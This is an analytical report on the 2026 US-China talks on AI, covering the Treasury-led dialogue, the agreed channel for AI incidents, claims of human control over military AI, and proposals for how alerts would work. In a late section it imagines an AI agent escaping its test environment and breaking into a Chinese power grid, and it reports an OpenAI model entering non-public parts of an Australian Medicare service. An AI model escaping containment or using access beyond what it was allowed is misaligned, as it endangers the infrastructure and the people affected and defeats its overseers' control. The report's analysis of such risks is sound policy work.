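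Bessent and Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bank lent the rooms because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of the area, and that the bank took no part in the talks. Lower-ranking officials continued the talks on Monday.

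The eighth round of the economic and trade consultations covered AI along with tariffs and the new Board of Trade. Chen's sources had expected talks on AI alone.

Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and more openness between the two leading AI powers (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). He described the system as a way to communicate, not a treaty. Greer said the talks had excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

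The Chinese side said much less. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) gave AI one sentence and left out the American proposal. According to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026), Bessent called the meeting successful and said the two sides would meet again, but gave no details. One consultant, in written comments to the Associated Press, described the alert system as an "initial outcome" of the talks. That was premature, because Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still presented it as an American proposal.

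The format differed from Geneva's in almost every respect:

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders | White House and State Department officials | Treasury secretary and trade representative |
| Chinese leader | Head of a Foreign Ministry department | Vice premier |
| Subject | AI only | Trade and AI |
| Chip controls | Raised by the Chinese side | Excluded, according to Greer |
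| Specific proposal made public | None | Incident alerts |

Neither government called the New York session a resumption of the Geneva talks. Guo had spoken in May of launching a dialogue, and Bessent had said that the two powers were "going to start talking". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that on 24 September China's Commerce Ministry called the session the "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultations. That wording places the new talks in a different series, under a different ministry, without denying that Geneva happened. Analysts often write of the talks "restarting", which is fair as to their subject, though officially the dialogue was new.

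### Should the Treasury lead?

The best argument for the Treasury is that Bessent could get decisions made. Trump had already given him authority over the trade negotiations, and he met regularly with a high-ranking counterpart, He Lifeng. The Asia Society adds that Bessent has a long-standing interest in AI and that AI overlaps with the Treasury's work on financial stability. The officials who went to Geneva lacked comparable standing and could not commit either government to much.

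Senior officials do not necessarily have technical knowledge, however. All four whom Stanciuc names as attending in New York work on trade or finance. The Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the many agencies that handle it. It calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", because power lies mostly with people who cannot test frontier models rather than with those who can.

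Most of the US government's testing expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre cannot block a model's release, and its position within the government is weak. In April the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024.

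Singer, like MacCarthy and Schonander, faults Beijing's choice of delegates to the Geneva talks, but the Asia Society says that generalists staffed the channel on both sides and that this is the main reason it did not survive the change of president. Both accounts lead to the advice that specialists should accompany senior officials. Singer also wants the US government to consult AI companies closely, while keeping their commercial interests in mind, so that officials do not accidentally give away secrets.

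The other objection is that trade bargaining could take over the safety talks. Singer rejects any deal in which Washington loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and MacCarthy and Schonander want the two subjects kept apart. Greer's exclusion of chips formally met that demand, but the same four people were negotiating tariffs in the same building. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could collapse too.

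A channel separate from trade would not necessarily be safer. The Geneva talks were separate and lapsed after one meeting. The two countries' military talks were also separate, and they stopped in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Trade talks at least give officials on both sides a strong reason to keep meeting.

The Treasury was a reasonable choice for setting up an alert system, which first requires a senior person on each side who will answer. It is less suited to comparing safety tests or working out why a model failed. Beijing, too, would have to choose its experts for that work. Vice Premier He Lifeng is responsible for finance and trade, while another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, coordinates technology policy. China's nearest equivalent to the American testing centre, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions that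 does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

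## What the two governments agreed, September to December 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to the alert system that Bessent had just proposed in New York. The White House published its account late on the 25th, and Beijing published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. Each passage is three sentences long, and the two match so closely that officials must have negotiated the wording.

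| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for SI incidents | A "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents |

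Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they counted the New York session as the first. Neither passage mentions non-state actors, although Bessent had promised a "protocol" against them in May.

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed AI seventh among the eight results. Below the list, Xinhua added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter if an AI incident involved military computers.

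### The name and the limits

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (IANS, 2026) reports that Trump prefers the term because "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and on 29 September he signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, so even if Xi did agree to the new term, his officials have not adopted it.

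The channel for "SI incidents" covers AI as it exists today, as the Chinese wording confirms. The administration uses "superintelligence" for all AI, whereas researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people.

On 24 September, before the talks began, Trump wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was also China's position (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi nevertheless urged safeguards at the White House that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

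The administration also remained opposed to global governance of AI. At the UN a year earlier, Kratsios had rejected centralised international control. In the week of the visit, officials criticised AI developers for proposing "globalist governance", according to Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026). The September agreement was consistent with this position, because exchanging views and sending alerts does not restrict what any company may build.

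### Bessent's agenda

Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. Its purpose, he said, was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that besides the alerts he expected the two sides to compare good practice in two areas:

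- evaluating and testing advanced models before their release
- keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

China's public summary mentioned neither area (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), so they may have been only American hopes. They resemble what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July, a modest exchange of technical practice rather than an arms-control negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to exclude policy on open models, and Chinese access to American ones, from the talks.

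Comparing test methods is easier than comparing results, because a government can explain how it tests a model without revealing what the model did. But some methods are sensitive too. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, for example, shows which steps a weapon-maker finds hard. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might start with non-sensitive technical information.

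### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) carries the full Chinese readout. According to the readout, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", and Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The readout uses the American term "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "AI" for Xi's.

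The readout does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, but the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could include AI.

Trump told the APEC leaders that day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he added that the technology's harmful elements needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). His administration had opposed such regulation since 2025.

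On television Trump sounded more supportive of safety rules than he had in September. He told Fox News that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026) dates the interview to the evening of 18 November in Washington, which was the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen, so he probably spoke before the meeting. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that he also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, but he did not name any.

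### Humans and military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements, AsiaOne reported.

The Chinese readout does not confirm this. Xi's line about human control could cover weapons, but he had used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September, when nobody reported a military agreement. Bessent may have accurately described something Xi said in the room, or he may have turned a general remark into a commitment.

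The Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima statement of 2024, although it would cover much more. In Lima, both governments published the same commitment, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would apply to every major military operation, but his account is the only evidence for it.

Bessent's wording is also looser, because he spoke only of human involvement, while the Lima statement requires human control over the decision. An officer who approves a long list of targets that software has chosen is involved, even if they have only a few seconds to look at each one. Bessent did not define "major" or say whether a cyberattack could count. Experts cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* have proposed requiring human control over cyberattacks with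 serious consequences.

Even firm human control would not remove all of the danger. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could help start a nuclear war by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information in a crisis. A person would still make the decision in that case, but would make it badly.

### The November exchange and the Miami summit

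There is no public record of a separate session of the dialogue in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. The leaders' meeting there may have been the promised exchange. IANS, citing Yonhap, had interpreted the September text that way, and Bessent said in his speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

If so, the two governments kept to their timetable, but the meeting also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran. An hour on all those subjects would have left no time to compare methods of testing models. If the governments had instead meant to hold a session for officials, they seem to have missed their first deadline.

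Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their agenda there is mostly trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports in each direction and decide what follows the truce that expires on 10 January.

### If an AI agent broke into the other country's computers

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes its test environment and gets into the control computers of a Chinese electricity grid. Engineers in China see commands arriving from American servers but cannot tell whether this is an accident, a crime or an attack by the US military.

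Something similar has already happened to Australia, an American ally. During an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service, EconoTimes reports. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The September texts establish only that the two governments will have a channel for AI incidents. Bessent's speech added a little detail. The most complete public design for such a channel is *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the think tank IAPS published after the May summit.

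| Question | September texts | Bessent's speech | Elmgren and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts? | Not stated | A "serious" incident | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who calls? | Not stated | The government whose country's model is involved | Foreign ministries, with technical agencies |
| How soon? | Not stated | Swiftly | No fixed limit, but faster than existing hotlines |
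| What must an alert contain? | Not stated | Not stated | Technical facts, on a standard form |
| Must the other side respond? | Not stated | Not stated | No, the channel is voluntary |

Under Bessent's description, Washington would place the call in the grid case, but the company may not yet have told Washington what happened. The usual model for the channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States set up under a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union and which exchanges arms-control notices with its Russian counterpart around the clock. Al-Sayed points out that those notices concern the governments' own actions. The most advanced AI belongs to private companies, and some recent break-ins came to light only because the companies reported them.

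The Chinese engineers might well notice the intrusion first. Under the published terms, Beijing could use the channel to ask what was happening, but Washington would not have to answer.

Washington would also have to decide how much to disclose. The Chinese operator would need to know which flaw the agent had used to get in so that it could fix it, but Chinese hackers could use the same information to enter American systems with that flaw. Officials would find this easier to settle before an incident than during one.

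Elmgren and Koh's definition would cover the grid case, because a blackout endangers lives. It would probably not cover a quiet theft of data, though that could cause just as much suspicion. They would also keep arguments over attribution out of the channel and handle clearly hostile government acts elsewhere, which should stop the channel from filling with accusations. But the Chinese engineers could not tell at first whether the act was hostile, and the most useful thing Washington could tell them is that it was not.

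The two authors also suggest that the State Department answer the line on the American side, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In China, the Foreign Ministry would work with the internet regulator. They want civilian hosts because they expect military lines to be more exposed to political quarrels, and regular non-emergency messages to keep the line working. The two governments have not said whether the Treasury, which negotiated the channel, would also run it.

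In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose placing the alert line within a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions beforehand and review each incident afterwards, so that they could correct a threshold that had proved too high or too low. This matters because neither government has much experience of such incidents.

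### Does the channel lower the risk?

The argument for the channel is that a mistake about who is attacking could do extremely serious harm, while sending a message is easy. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington had to send messages home by telegraph runner, according to Lawfare, and the two governments agreed on a hotline the following year. Calls on the existing telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage in that time.

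In the worst case, an agent might get into military systems that handle both conventional and nuclear forces. Al-Sayed notes that American policy set out in 2022 suggests the country might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks. A quick explanation could then matter more than any agreement about testing.

The government receiving an alert would not have to take it on trust. If Washington identified the machines the agent was using and said when they would shut down, Chinese engineers could check both. A government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident, but it would have to give up the attack for its account to pass those checks.

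The case that the channel is symbolic starts from China's record with hotlines. Elmgren and Koh recount that American calls went unanswered after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left the defence link unused during the disputes over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and a Chinese balloon in 2023. Each time, Beijing was able to talk but chose not to, and it could make the same choice after an AI incident.

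The grid case differs from the precedents of 1999 and 2001, when Beijing knew that American forces were involved and was angry with them, so it had less need of an explanation. In the grid case, Beijing would not know what was happening and would have a strong reason to answer a call. Once it knew that an American company was responsible, however, it could go back to not answering.

Al-Sayed makes a different objection, that the channel is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them to account. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escape that a company has not disclosed. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is poor, but reply that a channel takes time to build and that waiting for good reporting first may take too long. Their reply is convincing for incidents that a company notices and admits, but Al-Sayed is right that the channel would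 not help with the others.

The sceptics' best evidence so far is how little the governments have settled. By mid-November they had not said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, and the published accounts of Shenzhen did not add either detail. Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. But two months is not long for rivals to set up a new arrangement, and supplying the missing details would not require either country to give up technology or loosen an export control. They could name contacts and send a test message without settling any of their larger disputes.
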